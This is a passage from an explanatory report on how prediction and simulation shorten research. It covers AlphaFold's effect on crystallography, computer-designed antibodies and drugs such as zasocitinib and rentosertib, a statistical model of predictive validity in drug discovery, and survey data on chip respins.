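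AlphaFold 3 can predict many of these combinations, but other limits remain. AIhub's *Towards experiment guided AlphaFold* (2026) notes that AlphaFold tends to predict only the dominant shape of a protein that has several, and describes a new method that corrects this by guiding the program with experimental data. The method may improve predictions, but someone still has to collect the data.

Habit may also play a part. Hill and Stein suggest that structural biologists may go on doing experiments because they are trained to, even when the results add little. Good journals still publish the structures, which is some evidence against this, but it is not strong evidence because the referees are often structural biologists too.

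### How predictions shorten an experiment

AlphaFold can save laboratory work even when researchers still need an experiment. In crystallography, the detector records the strength of each scattered X-ray but not its phase, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle. Researchers need both strength and phase to work out where the atoms are.

If researchers already have the structure of a similar protein, they can use it to estimate the missing phases, a technique called molecular replacement. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, this requires no additional experimental work. Without a similar structure, researchers normally have to make a separate measurement. For example, they may produce the protein again with selenium atoms in it, grow new crystals and measure them at a carefully chosen X-ray wavelength. A predicted structure can replace the similar protein's structure and make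 this extra work unnecessary.

Hill and Stein found that crystallographers quickly began to use predictions this way. The table shows how often they used molecular replacement, grouped by the protein's similarity to its closest relative in the archive.

| Similarity to the closest solved protein | Before AlphaFold | Increase afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None found | just under 50 per cent | 21 percentage points |
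| Up to 33 per cent | just over 70 per cent | 12 percentage points |
| More than 33 per cent | about 90 per cent | 5 to 7 percentage points |

The increase was largest for the least familiar proteins, where AlphaFold added the most information. By early 2024, more than half of the molecular replacements for proteins without a close relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10 per cent for other proteins.

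Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024), in *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*, tested how often the separate measurement was still necessary. They tried to use predictions to solve 406 structures from 2022 and 2023 that researchers had originally solved with such a measurement. About 87 per cent could be solved with little or no editing of the prediction, and only 12 structures could not be solved by any method they tried. In the automated tests, they judged success by comparing their result with the published structure, which a laboratory working on a new protein could not do. Even so, most of these measurements were probably unnecessary for finding the phases.

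The total saving is smaller than this suggests. During the same period, laboratories deposited 10,084 structures solved by molecular replacement, so the separate measurement was needed or chosen for only about 4 per cent of the combined total. Researchers still have to make the protein, crystallise it and collect X-ray data, and AlphaFold does little to speed up crystallisation.

AlphaFold may speed up the analysis that follows data collection. In Hill and Stein's data, the median time from collecting the data to depositing the structure was 11 months, although some of that time probably went on other experiments and writing the paper. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes software that automatically alternates between predicting the structure and fitting it to the data, so that each improved fit can lead to a better prediction.

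### Why AlphaFold's users deposit more structures

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 deposited experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. An increase would be expected if AlphaFold makes experiments easier. The report identifies these researchers by their citations and matches them with others who had similar careers beforehand.

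The difference between this result and Hill and Stein's flat total may come from who chose to use AlphaFold. Suppose five laboratories each deposit three structures a year and five others each deposit two. If only the first five adopt AlphaFold and it has no effect, its users will still deposit 50 per cent more than the others, while the total stays at 25. Hill and Stein mention a 2026 study by Zhengyi Yu in which highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it.

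Matching researchers by their past careers removes some of this bias, but it doesn't account for their plans. A biologist who has just grown a good crystal has a reason to use AlphaFold, but would probably deposit a structure soon even without it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that differences in resources or priorities could explain part of their result, and that they cannot establish cause and effect.

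Selection could also hide a benefit of AlphaFold, if researchers use it for harder proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found evidence suggesting that they do: structures whose papers cite AlphaFold tend to come from poorer X-ray data. A laboratory might then deposit no more structures than before, even though AlphaFold had saved it a lot of work on each.

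The results may be compatible even if AlphaFold caused the whole difference. Sun and colleagues link 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold. If the laboratories behind them produced 45 per cent more than they otherwise would have, that would raise the field's total by only about 7 per cent. Hill and Stein could easily have missed an increase of that size, because they had no field without AlphaFold to compare with and the number of deposits varies from quarter to quarter.

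### Which proteins gained attention

Mohnen and Gans calculated AlphaFold's coverage of each of 530,495 proteins, meaning the share of amino acids it predicts with reasonable confidence, and compared how deposits of experimental structures changed after the release. Deposits rose by 41 per cent more for a fully covered protein than for one with no coverage. For proteins that already had an experimental structure, the difference was 64 per cent. Very few proteins have no coverage, so comparing the top and bottom quarters is more realistic. Those differences were 14 per cent for all proteins and 21 per cent for proteins that already had an experimental structure.

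These figures compare proteins with one another, so they do not mean that the field deposited 41 per cent more structures. Much of the growth was in structures that show a known protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule, information that AlphaFold 2's predictions lack. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and those proteins tended to be similar to ones already solved.

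Sun and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about unfamiliar proteins. Before the release, these proteins' share of new structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The share then stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the old trend had continued. The change was mainly in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicts with confidence.

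The two studies use different comparisons, and both have weaknesses. The decline that Sun and colleagues measured might have slowed without AlphaFold, because a share cannot keep falling at the same rate forever. Mohnen and Gans found that laboratories had begun to move away from first structures of well-predicted proteins before AlphaFold existed, so AlphaFold may not have caused the pattern they observed. It is therefore unclear whether AlphaFold has made structural biologists more adventurous.

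Hill and Stein also studied the much larger group of biologists who use structures without determining them. Of 546,646 proteins in a curated database, 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold's release. AlphaFold gave biologists a great deal of new information about the rest, but little about that 8 per cent. Hill and Stein counted the papers on each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out those that reported structures. Papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers on solved ones, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release.

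The increase for unsolved proteins is only relative to solved ones. On Hill and Stein's middle estimate, the recorded number of papers a year fell by about 26 per cent for unsolved proteins and 39 per cent for solved ones, probably because the curators had not yet added many recent papers. If they add papers on unsolved proteins sooner than papers on solved ones, some of the apparent gain is an artefact. Only about 2 per cent of the papers from 2024 cite AlphaFold, so if it caused the whole increase, most of the biologists it influenced must not have cited it. Papers on unsolved proteins do cite it about 50 per cent more often than papers on solved ones, which supports Hill and Stein's explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

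They found no similar increase in early drug research. Their measure was the number of published tests of whether a small molecule acts on a given protein. For unsolved proteins it rose by 2 per cent relative to solved ones, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about 22 per cent to a rise of about 34 per cent. Drug companies also keep many of their tests secret. Hill and Stein suggest that chemists need to know what a protein does in a disease before they look for a drug that acts on it, and a structure alone does not tell them that. (Structure prediction also helps researchers design new proteins, which these counts do not measure.)

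### Work per structure and work in total

Determining a single structure can now take less laboratory work, especially if the protein has no close relative in the archive. But the field has not visibly reduced its experiments, possibly because researchers use the time they save to do more. If AlphaFold removed a fifth of the work from every structure, laboratories could deposit 25 per cent more structures with the same total effort.

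Deposits have not risen nearly that much since the release. The average saving may therefore be small, as one would expect if most projects never needed the extra phase measurement. Laboratories may also have spent the time they saved on harder proteins. Counting deposits cannot distinguish between these explanations, because easy and difficult structures count equally.

It also leaves out experiments that never took place because someone used a prediction instead. There is no good estimate of their number, but it must be a tiny fraction of AlphaFold's 200 million predictions. Determining that many structures by experiment would cost $20 trillion at $100,000 each, so almost all the predictions are for proteins whose structures no laboratory would have determined.

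Hill and Stein give an example of how such a prediction helped the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who wanted to know how sperm recognise Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein that had no experimental structure and no known role in reproduction. This led her team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer. The team could skip determining Tmem81's structure, but it still had to do experiments to test the idea.

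## Molecules designed by computer, in the laboratory and in patients

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that already exist, but someone inventing a medicine usually needs a new molecule. That molecule has to attach to a particular protein in the body, called the target, and change what the protein does. Drug companies traditionally found such molecules by testing thousands or millions of candidates. Computer programs can now suggest candidates that are much more likely to attach, so laboratories can make fewer of them. Companies still run years of trials to find out whether attaching to the target helps patients.

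### Designing an antibody on a computer

An antibody is a Y-shaped protein that the immune system makes to attach to germs and other foreign material. Six loops at the tip of each arm make most of the contact with the target, while the rest of the protein varies little between antibodies. To get a new antibody, a company can inject the target into an animal and collect the antibodies the animal produces, or search a huge collection of antibody variants. Neither method gives much control over where on the target the antibody attaches, which can determine whether it blocks the target or only attaches to it.

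Levine, King and colleagues, in *Origin-1*, describe how the biotechnology company Absci designs the loops by computer:

1. The designers choose a patch on the target's surface and a standard antibody, leaving its loops blank.
2. A program starts with atoms in random positions and adjusts them in many small steps until they form an antibody gripping the patch. It learned to do this by practising on known structures to which the team had added random errors.
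3. Another program chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape.
4. A scoring program predicts how the antibody and target would fit together, and the designers keep the designs with the best scores.
5. The laboratory makes those designs and measures whether they attach.

Scoring is difficult because general structure-prediction programs are poor at predicting how an antibody sits on its target, so Absci built a specialised scorer. Like AlphaFold, the method depends on a lot of earlier laboratory work, because Absci trained its programs on antibody structures from 10,045 entries in the Protein Data Bank.

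### Twenty designs instead of thousands

Chai Discovery reported a large improvement in hit rate in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025). Its program, Chai-2, designed antibodies or nanobodies (a smaller, simpler kind) for 52 targets, none of which had a known antibody structure for the program to copy. The laboratory tested at most 20 designs per target, in a single round, and 16 per cent of them attached to their target. Half the targets had at least one hit, and the process took less than two weeks. According to the paper, earlier computational methods had hit rates more than 100 times lower and needed thousands to millions of designs to find hits reliably.

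Chai-2's success rate averaged 16 per cent, but the successes were concentrated on some of the targets. If each design had a 16 per cent chance, independently of the others, 20 designs would produce a hit for 97 per cent of targets, or about 50 of the 52. Chai-2 produced hits for only 26. If the laboratory tested similar numbers of designs for each target, about a third of the designs for those 26 worked, and five designs would usually have been enough to find a hit. For the other 26, even 20 were too few, perhaps because designs from one program can share a mistake.

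Absci chose harder targets for Origin-1. No known structure showed any of the ten targets, or any close relative, bound to another protein. With fewer than 100 designs for each target, the team found usable antibodies for four. It then used electron microscopy to check how some of them attached, and the results closely matched the designs. This is good evidence that the program correctly predicted how the antibodies would fit, rather than succeeding by luck.

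These projects needed far fewer tests than a traditional search, but the number of rounds fell much less. A laboratory can search millions of antibodies in one tube by having each yeast cell or virus carry a different one on its surface, then keeping those that stick to the target. Replacing a million such tests with 20 may therefore save only a few rounds. Having fewer designs also lets the laboratory examine each one more thoroughly, which may be a more important benefit. Absci made full-sized antibodies and tested the hits for purity, clumping, stability when heated and a tendency to stick to the wrong molecules. Such problems might otherwise appear only in a later round.

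Both companies chose the targets, decided what counted as a hit, and reported the results of their own programs. Levine and colleagues say several other developers disclose too little about their methods for outsiders to judge them.

Attaching to the target is only an early step. One of Absci's antibodies was meant to block a protein involved in inflammation. The team had to make and test improved versions before one halved the protein's activity at a concentration of 104 nanomoles per litre. Many antibodies on the market work at a hundredth of that concentration or less. An antibody must also survive in the body, avoid provoking an immune reaction and act on a target that matters in the disease.

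### Choosing which molecules to make

Most pills contain small molecules with a few dozen atoms. Chemists make each candidate molecule separately, often in several steps, so avoiding a poor one saves more work than it does with antibodies. Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is one of the most advanced examples of computer design. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with the software company Schrödinger. In psoriasis, the immune system attacks the skin, and zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on signals causing inflammation.

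TYK2 has three close relatives, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, and blocking them can cause blood clots and other harm. The team first targeted the part of TYK2 that catalyzes its chemical reaction. This part is almost identical in all four proteins, so the team had to predict small differences in how strongly each molecule would bind to each protein.

Schrödinger calculates such differences with a method called free energy perturbation. Simulating a molecule as it finds its way into a protein would take far too long. Instead, the program gradually turns molecule A into a similar molecule B, once inside the protein and once in water. Then

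difference in binding energy = energy change inside the protein − energy change in water

No chemist could transform one molecule into another like this, but the answer is still valid because the energy difference depends only on the start and end points. The program must be very accurate to be useful, because an error of one kilocalorie per mole changes the predicted binding strength about fivefold.

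Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* (2024) describes how the team used these calculations. The chemists and modellers listed 4,000 promising molecules, and the program scored them for strength, selectivity and solubility. The team made only 46, and nine of those (20 per cent) met all the project's requirements, which is impressive. But the team did not make a comparison group of molecules picked by chemists alone, so nobody can tell how much the calculations added.

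None of those nine molecules became zasocitinib. They were much less likely to block JAK2, but only moderately less likely to block JAK1 and JAK3. Around the same time, scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb published evidence that a drug could switch TYK2 off by attaching to a different part of it, one that varies much more between proteins. Nimbus started again at the new site instead of taking its first candidate into human trials.

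In the second search, the team screened 2.4 million commercially available molecules by computer against several crystal structures of the new site. Within three months it had several families of molecules that attached extremely strongly. It chose one family partly because it resembled a molecule Bristol Myers Squibb had already published, and in less than two years it had a drug ready for development. The calculations clearly helped, but the team had already learned from other people's experiments which site to target and what a good molecule might look like.

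*Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an article in Schrödinger's own magazine, Extrapolations, reports that the team assessed more than 13,000 molecules with free energy calculations, and that assessing them in a laboratory would have taken over five years. Without the calculations, the team would never have made that many molecules, so the calculations did not necessarily save five years.

Schrödinger gives more realistic numbers in a slide comparing its platform with traditional methods. A traditional project makes about 5,000 molecules over four to six years, while one using its software makes fewer than 1,000 over 1.5 to three years. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but even if they are accurate, making a fifth as many molecules shortens a project by only about half, probably because the number of rounds falls by less than the number of tests.

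Nimbus's founders expected to produce five drug candidates in two years with $10 million. According to Jeb Keiper, the company's chief executive, it took five years and $50 million to produce one.

### From a strong molecule to a treatment

Schrödinger's measurements of zasocitinib show how much results can differ between a simple test and a living system. The table gives the concentration at which the drug occupied half of the target or halved a particular signal.

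| Test | Concentration (nanomoles per litre) |
|---|---|
| Purified part of TYK2 | 0.0038 |
| Human immune cells | 8.4 |
| Human blood | 51 |
| Rat blood | 91 |
| Mouse blood | 347 |

Blocking the signal in human blood took about 13,000 times the drug concentration needed to occupy half of the purified protein. Some difference is normal because the tests measure different things, and the drug still works well at a practical dose. But a calculation of binding strength could not have predicted the concentration needed in blood without a good model of everything else that happens there. The concentrations needed in mouse and human blood also differ about sevenfold, although the target and the drug's intended effect are the same.

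Zasocitinib has since done well in patients. In two phase III trials, the large trials that companies need for approval, about 70 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. It also beat Sotyktu, Bristol Myers Squibb's drug for the same site on TYK2. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35 per cent of patients, over 2.5 times the share for Sotyktu. This suggests that Nimbus found a better molecule for a site that was already known to work, although the trial cannot show how much of the credit belongs to the software. (The headline calls the pill AI-designed, but the main calculations simulated physics.)

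The Japanese company Takeda, which bought the drug from Nimbus, announced in September 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted its application for approval. The agency plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027, and European regulators are also reviewing the drug.

By then, the project will have taken more than 15 years. LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus' Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022), written by a co-founder of Nimbus, dates the first computer screen to late 2011 and the application to start human trials to November 2019. Schrödinger's case study dates the companies' collaboration on TYK2 to 2016, which makes the discovery look much faster. Discovery therefore took about eight years from the first screen, and trials and review will have taken more than seven. Even if the team had designed the drug instantly, the project would have been only about twice as fast.

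### A new target as well as a new molecule

Rentosertib is a more ambitious test of computer-aided discovery, because software helped choose the target as well as the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico's software picked out the protein TNIK as a target. According to the leader of the drug's phase III trial, nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

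*AI Meets IPF*, an article by Insilico scientists, reports that the company takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a molecule for development, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in the industry. It notes, however, that this speed is worthless if the drugs fail in trials.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the first trial of the drug in people with the disease. The trial compared three doses with a placebo in 71 patients over 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on the placebo. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

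A difference of 118 millilitres would be valuable if it were real and lasting, but each group had only about 18 patients. If individual changes typically differ from the average by 200 millilitres, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 130 millilitres, so chance alone could plausibly explain the result. The trial also had three chances to find a good dose, which makes one lucky result more likely.

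Insilico has started a larger trial to find out, and the first patient received a dose in September 2026. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a plan to treat 320 patients with the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. If the groups are equal in size and individual changes vary as much as in the example above, the margin of error would fall to about 44 millilitres. In the announcement, the trial's leader expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. This last stage alone would take about three times as long as Insilico's average discovery project.

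Before zasocitinib entered phase III, trials of Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 at this site helps people with psoriasis, so zasocitinib's trials mainly had to test whether it was a good molecule. Rentosertib's trials also have to test whether its target, TNIK, matters in the disease the drug is meant to treat. If it doesn't, even a perfect TNIK blocker won't work as a treatment.

### Success rates in trials

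Results from a larger group of drugs suggest a similar difference between making a good molecule and choosing a useful target. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted the trial results of molecules from biotechnology companies built around AI. In phase I, which usually tests safety and dosage in a small number of people, 80 to 90 per cent succeeded, compared with roughly half across the industry. In phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work in patients, about 40 per cent succeeded, close to the usual rate.

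One would expect this if computers have become good at designing safe molecules that the body absorbs well, but not at predicting which targets matter in a disease. However, the results are early, and only about two dozen molecules had finished phase I and about ten had finished phase II. If the true success rate in phase II were 30 per cent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least four out of ten molecules would succeed. The results therefore cannot rule out either a large improvement in phase II or no improvement.

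The phase I figure may also overstate the technology's success. A molecule can pass because its company decides to continue with it, and a small company with only one or two drugs has a strong reason to do so. Many of these companies also chose well-understood targets, where the likely side effects were already known from earlier drugs.

If the improvement in phase I is real, it reduces the number of attempts more than the time each attempt takes. If the phase I success rate rose from 50 to 85 per cent and later success rates stayed the same, companies would have to start about 40 per cent fewer drugs in trials for each one approved, but each successful drug would still have to go through all the same trials.

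### How well a cheap test predicts the real result

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer a mathematical explanation of why better molecules and faster testing may not produce many more medicines. They note that the number of molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing large collections of molecules fell about tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation.

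Their explanation depends on predictive validity, the correlation between how well candidates score in a test and how well they would work in patients. It is 1 if the test ranks the candidates perfectly and 0 if its scores are no better than random numbers. A test can give the same result every time and still have low predictive validity if it measures the wrong thing. The test could be a laboratory experiment, a computer simulation, a study in mice or an experienced chemist's opinion.

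In the model, each candidate has a test score *Y* and a true value in patients *R*. Both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is *ρ*. A company takes forward every candidate whose score is at least *y*, and a drug succeeds if its true value is at least *r*. The share of chosen candidates that succeed is

P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) ÷ P(*Y* ≥ *y*)

Suppose 1 per cent of all candidates would work in patients. The table shows the model's success rate for chosen candidates by how many the company tests for each one it takes forward.

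| Candidates tested for each one chosen | Success rate if *ρ* = 0.5 | Success rate if *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 10,000 | 35 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 100,000 | 46 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 57 per cent | 79 per cent |

A company that tests 10,000 candidates for each one it chooses, using a test with a predictive validity of 0.5, has a 35 per cent success rate. Testing ten times as many candidates raises the success rate to 46 per cent. Improving the test's predictive validity to 0.6 instead raises it to 52 per cent. The company would need to test nearly 40 times as many candidates to reach that rate with the original test.

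This happens because extreme scores become rare very quickly. Choosing the best 1 in 100,000 instead of the best 1 in 10,000 raises the average score of the chosen candidates only from 3.96 to 4.48 standard deviations above the mean, an increase of about 13 per cent. A candidate's expected true value is *ρ* times its score, so raising *ρ* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected value by 20 per cent.

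More testing achieves very little if the test is very poor. With a correlation of 0.1, testing a million candidates instead of 1,000 for each one chosen raises the success rate only from 2.3 to 3.3 per cent. Better prediction does not always have a clear advantage over more testing, though. At 1,000 candidates in the table, raising the correlation by 0.1 has about the same effect as testing ten times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley also found that the number of candidates matters more when predictive validity is already high and good candidates are extremely rare.

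Drug companies use a series of tests, so Scannell and Bosley also modelled several in a row. In one example, a tenth of the candidates are good enough, and each test passes the top tenth of scores. A company using one test with a correlation of 0.9 has to screen 14 candidates to find each good one. With two tests it has to screen 33 if every correlation is 0.7, and with three it has to screen 70 if every correlation is 0.6. The single good test is also wrong less often about the candidates it passes. Adding more mediocre tests therefore does not make up for the lack of a good one, partly because they also reject many good candidates.

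The model supports the explanation for the trial results. Suppose a simulation predicts a laboratory test, and tells designers nothing about patients beyond what the laboratory test would have told them. Then, in this model, the correlations multiply:

*ρ*(simulation, patients) = *ρ*(simulation, laboratory) × *ρ*(laboratory, patients)

If a laboratory test has a correlation of 0.5 with results in patients, a simulation that predicts the test result with a correlation of 0.8 has a correlation of 0.4 with results in patients. A perfect simulation of the test would reach only 0.5. Calculating binding strength faster and more accurately can help companies find more molecules that bind, but it cannot correct a mistaken belief that binding will cure the disease.

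Cheap simulation can still be useful at this limit, because it lets a company score a million molecules instead of 10,000. The table suggests that this 100-fold increase in screening would raise the success rate by only 22 percentage points, from 35 to 57 per cent, provided that the simulation predicted results in patients as well as the laboratory test does.

Historical evidence fits the model but does not prove Scannell and Bosley's explanation for rising costs. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues compare two periods in the search for antibiotics. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested around ten million against isolated bacterial proteins. The earlier method was more productive. Testing a compound in an infected animal shows whether it can reach the bacteria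 and kill them without killing the animal, which a test on a single protein cannot show. But the earlier researchers may also have had easier drugs to find, and regulators became stricter over the same decades.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best disease models became unnecessary once researchers had used them to find good drugs. Models of stomach acid, for example, led to drugs that work so well that companies had little reason to look for more. Researchers then moved to diseases with worse models, and kept using those models because they had nothing better.

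### Whether reasoning alone could improve prediction

A more capable reasoner might recognise from existing knowledge that a test is misleading. Scannell and colleagues describe how this could have happened in the search for early cancer drugs. Researchers tested candidate drugs in short experiments on fast-growing cancer cells. Some blood cancers double in one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Scientists had known since the 1960s that growth speed affects how a cancer responds to such drugs. The tests found drugs that worked well against a few fast-growing cancers, including childhood leukaemias, but did much less for most others. Someone who had compared the growth rates could have predicted this without treating any more patients.

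Checking a test in this way takes little work compared with running a trial. Scannell and colleagues estimate that an expert would need several weeks to draw up criteria for models of Alzheimer's disease, then one or two weeks to assess each mouse or rat model. An AI might do this for every disease model in use. It could also plan better combinations of tests. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a second test improves the choice most if it predicts results in patients but has little correlation with the first. A second test that mostly repeats the first and predicts patients' results poorly can make the choice worse.

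Genetics is another source of evidence that people may not fully use. Some people are born with a version of a gene that makes a protein less active, so their health suggests what a drug that blocks the protein would do. According to Scannell and colleagues, drug projects with support from human genetics are about twice as likely to succeed as others. Nimbus chose to work on TYK2 in 2011 partly because of such evidence, long before anyone had tested zasocitinib in a patient. Databases contain the genetic data and medical records of many people, and a better analyst could probably find more such clues without new measurements.

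These examples make it likely that thinking can raise predictive validity in some cases. The counterargument is that researchers often cannot tell whether they have succeeded. To measure a test's predictive validity directly, they would need to try a representative sample of candidates in people, including some that scored badly, but companies try only those that scored well. Even with a representative sample, it would take hundreds of results to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7. It can also take years or decades to learn whether a drug works, and many projects end for reasons unrelated to the test.

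Existing records may also lack the information needed. Genetic evidence is most useful when a single gene has a strong effect on a trait that closely resembles the disease, but many common diseases involve hundreds of genes with weak effects. A gene variant also acts from before birth, whereas a patient usually starts taking a drug after the disease has developed, when blocking the protein that the gene encodes may no longer help.

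New laboratory experiments can sometimes provide the missing information without new trials in people. For years, companies could hardly develop drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly, because they had no good way to make it copy itself in cells. Researchers then created replicons, pieces of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves reliably in cells, and companies could use them to find and improve drugs. In 2010, researchers altered mice so that their tumours had more varied genetic damage, as human tumours do. Switching off the gene that had started the cancer did far less good in these mice than in mice whose tumours had less varied damage. In both cases, scientists used their understanding of the disease to design a better test, but they also had to build it.

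Better reasoning therefore seems most likely to improve prediction when researchers have ignored relevant biology that is already known. When the biology is unknown, reasoning may still help by suggesting a more realistic laboratory model. But for a target like TNIK, with no earlier drug to learn from, even a good model leaves some doubt that only testing in patients can remove.

Scannell and colleagues suggest using old drug projects to check whether experts can tell good tests from bad ones. The experts would develop their criteria on some of the projects and try them on the rest. An existing set of results covers about 10,000 drugs and 1,400 diseases. For some combinations of mechanism and disease, every drug succeeded, and for others every drug failed.

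An AI could take the same test, but it might have read about the outcomes during its training. A fairer test would have AI models predict the results of phase II trials that have not finished, using only what was known when the trials began. If the models did much better than experienced researchers, they would be finding information that drug companies had missed.

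## Why new chips still need several production attempts

Most new chips need at least one correction after manufacture, and the share that need none seems to be falling. Yet if simulation can remove physical rounds anywhere, it should do so for digital chips. Engineers specify what each part must do, the parts follow simple rules of logic, and a computer can follow the same rules without approximation. Drugs should be a much harder case. A company can calculate exactly how strongly a molecule binds and still fail because nobody understands the disease well enough.

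### Checking a chip before it exists

Engineers describe a chip's behaviour in a specialised programming language, and software turns the description into a layout of transistors and wires. Before sending the layout to a factory, the engineers look for faults using simulation, emulation and mathematical proof.

A simulator computes every signal in the design at each tick of the chip's clock. Engineers can inspect any signal, which makes faults easy to trace, but simulating a whole chip is very slow. EE Times' *Addressing the new challenges of ASIC/SoC prototyping with FPGAs* gives typical speeds of 20 to 30 ticks per second. Many chips run at a billion ticks per second, so simulating one second of operation would take about 15 months.

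For longer runs, engineers use emulation, which means loading the design into other hardware that then behaves like the finished chip. The hardware may be a purpose-built machine or a set of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can change after manufacture. At a million ticks per second, the same second of operation takes about 17 minutes, which is fast enough to start an operating system before the chip is made.

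Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a given property for every possible input. For example, two 64-bit numbers can form about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs. Testing an adding circuit on all of them at a billion pairs per second would take about 10²² years, but a proof can cover every pair. Proving properties of a whole chip often takes an impractical amount of computation, so engineers usually prove properties of smaller blocks. A proof also covers only the properties that somebody thought to state.

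In a 2026 survey by Siemens, which sells software for designing and checking chips, engineers reported that this checking took up an average of 49 per cent of project time.

### What a respin costs

A factory first makes a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. It then builds the layers on a disc of silicon, which usually takes months. Engineers test the finished chips, and if they find a serious fault that software cannot work around, they correct the design and order another production run, called a respin.

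Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* puts the cost of a mask set for 3-nanometre chips at tens of millions of dollars. A respin can also make a company miss a whole product cycle, because the launch of a phone or car may depend on the chip. Some respins are much cheaper because engineers change only the upper layers of wiring and the factory can reuse the other masks.

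In the time formula, each respin adds a round with months of physical time, most of it spent on manufacturing. Testing can be extremely fast because a finished chip can do more work in a minute than the simulator above could do in 70 years. Engineers therefore learn a lot from the first chips even when their simulations were accurate.

### What the surveys found

Mentor Graphics, a chip-design software company, commissioned a survey of chip engineers in 2007 and repeated it in later years. Siemens has continued the surveys since it bought Mentor, and Wilson Research Group has carried out the more recent ones. One question is how many spins (rounds of fabrication) a project needed before production. Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) reports that about 30 per cent of projects over the previous 20 years had achieved first-silicon success, meaning they needed only one spin, and that the share then fell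 to 24 per cent. The table adds figures from Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017), later reports in the series and Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

| Survey | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 33 per cent |
| 2020 | 32 per cent |
| 2022 | 24 per cent |
| 2024 | 14 per cent |
| 2026 | 5 per cent |

The latest survey, Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), had 604 participants. Of these, 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits and 284 on FPGAs, which have no spins because users can reprogram them. Five per cent of 320 is only 16 people, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Chance alone therefore cannot explain such a low figure, but the choice of participants might explain part of it.

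Until 2022, the organisers recruited people from industry lists, including members of a Siemens training site. In 2024 they began to use a company that supplies survey participants, and screened them for relevant experience. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns that results from before and after this change are not directly comparable. The change may explain some of the fall from 24 to 14 per cent. It cannot explain the earlier fall from 32 to 24, or the later fall from 14 to 5, because the 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited people in the same way. However, more of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design.

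The figures also come from engineers' own reports, not factory records, and engineers might differ on whether a planned second version counts as a respin. Surveying people instead of projects probably gives extra weight to large projects, which have more engineers who could take part.

Siemens has an interest in the survey results because companies that worry about faults may buy more of its software. Siemens' *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* explains that the company also writes the questions and analyses the answers. But the results were fairly stable for many years, even though a decline would have helped sales then too.

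FPGA projects show a similar trend. The share that let no serious fault reach production fell from 22 per cent in 2016 to 16 per cent in 2022, and only about 2 per cent of participants claimed this in 2026. These figures come from the same surveys and have the same weaknesses. Most chips probably need more than one spin, and first-time success has probably become rarer, but the true decline may be smaller than the table shows.

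### Which faults lead to respins

Faults in a chip's logic are the most common reported cause of respins, and *Part 12* names design errors as the main source of those faults. It also mentions specifications that are wrong, incomplete or still changing. A simulator can only compare a design with what engineers think it should do, so a chip can pass every check and still behave incorrectly.

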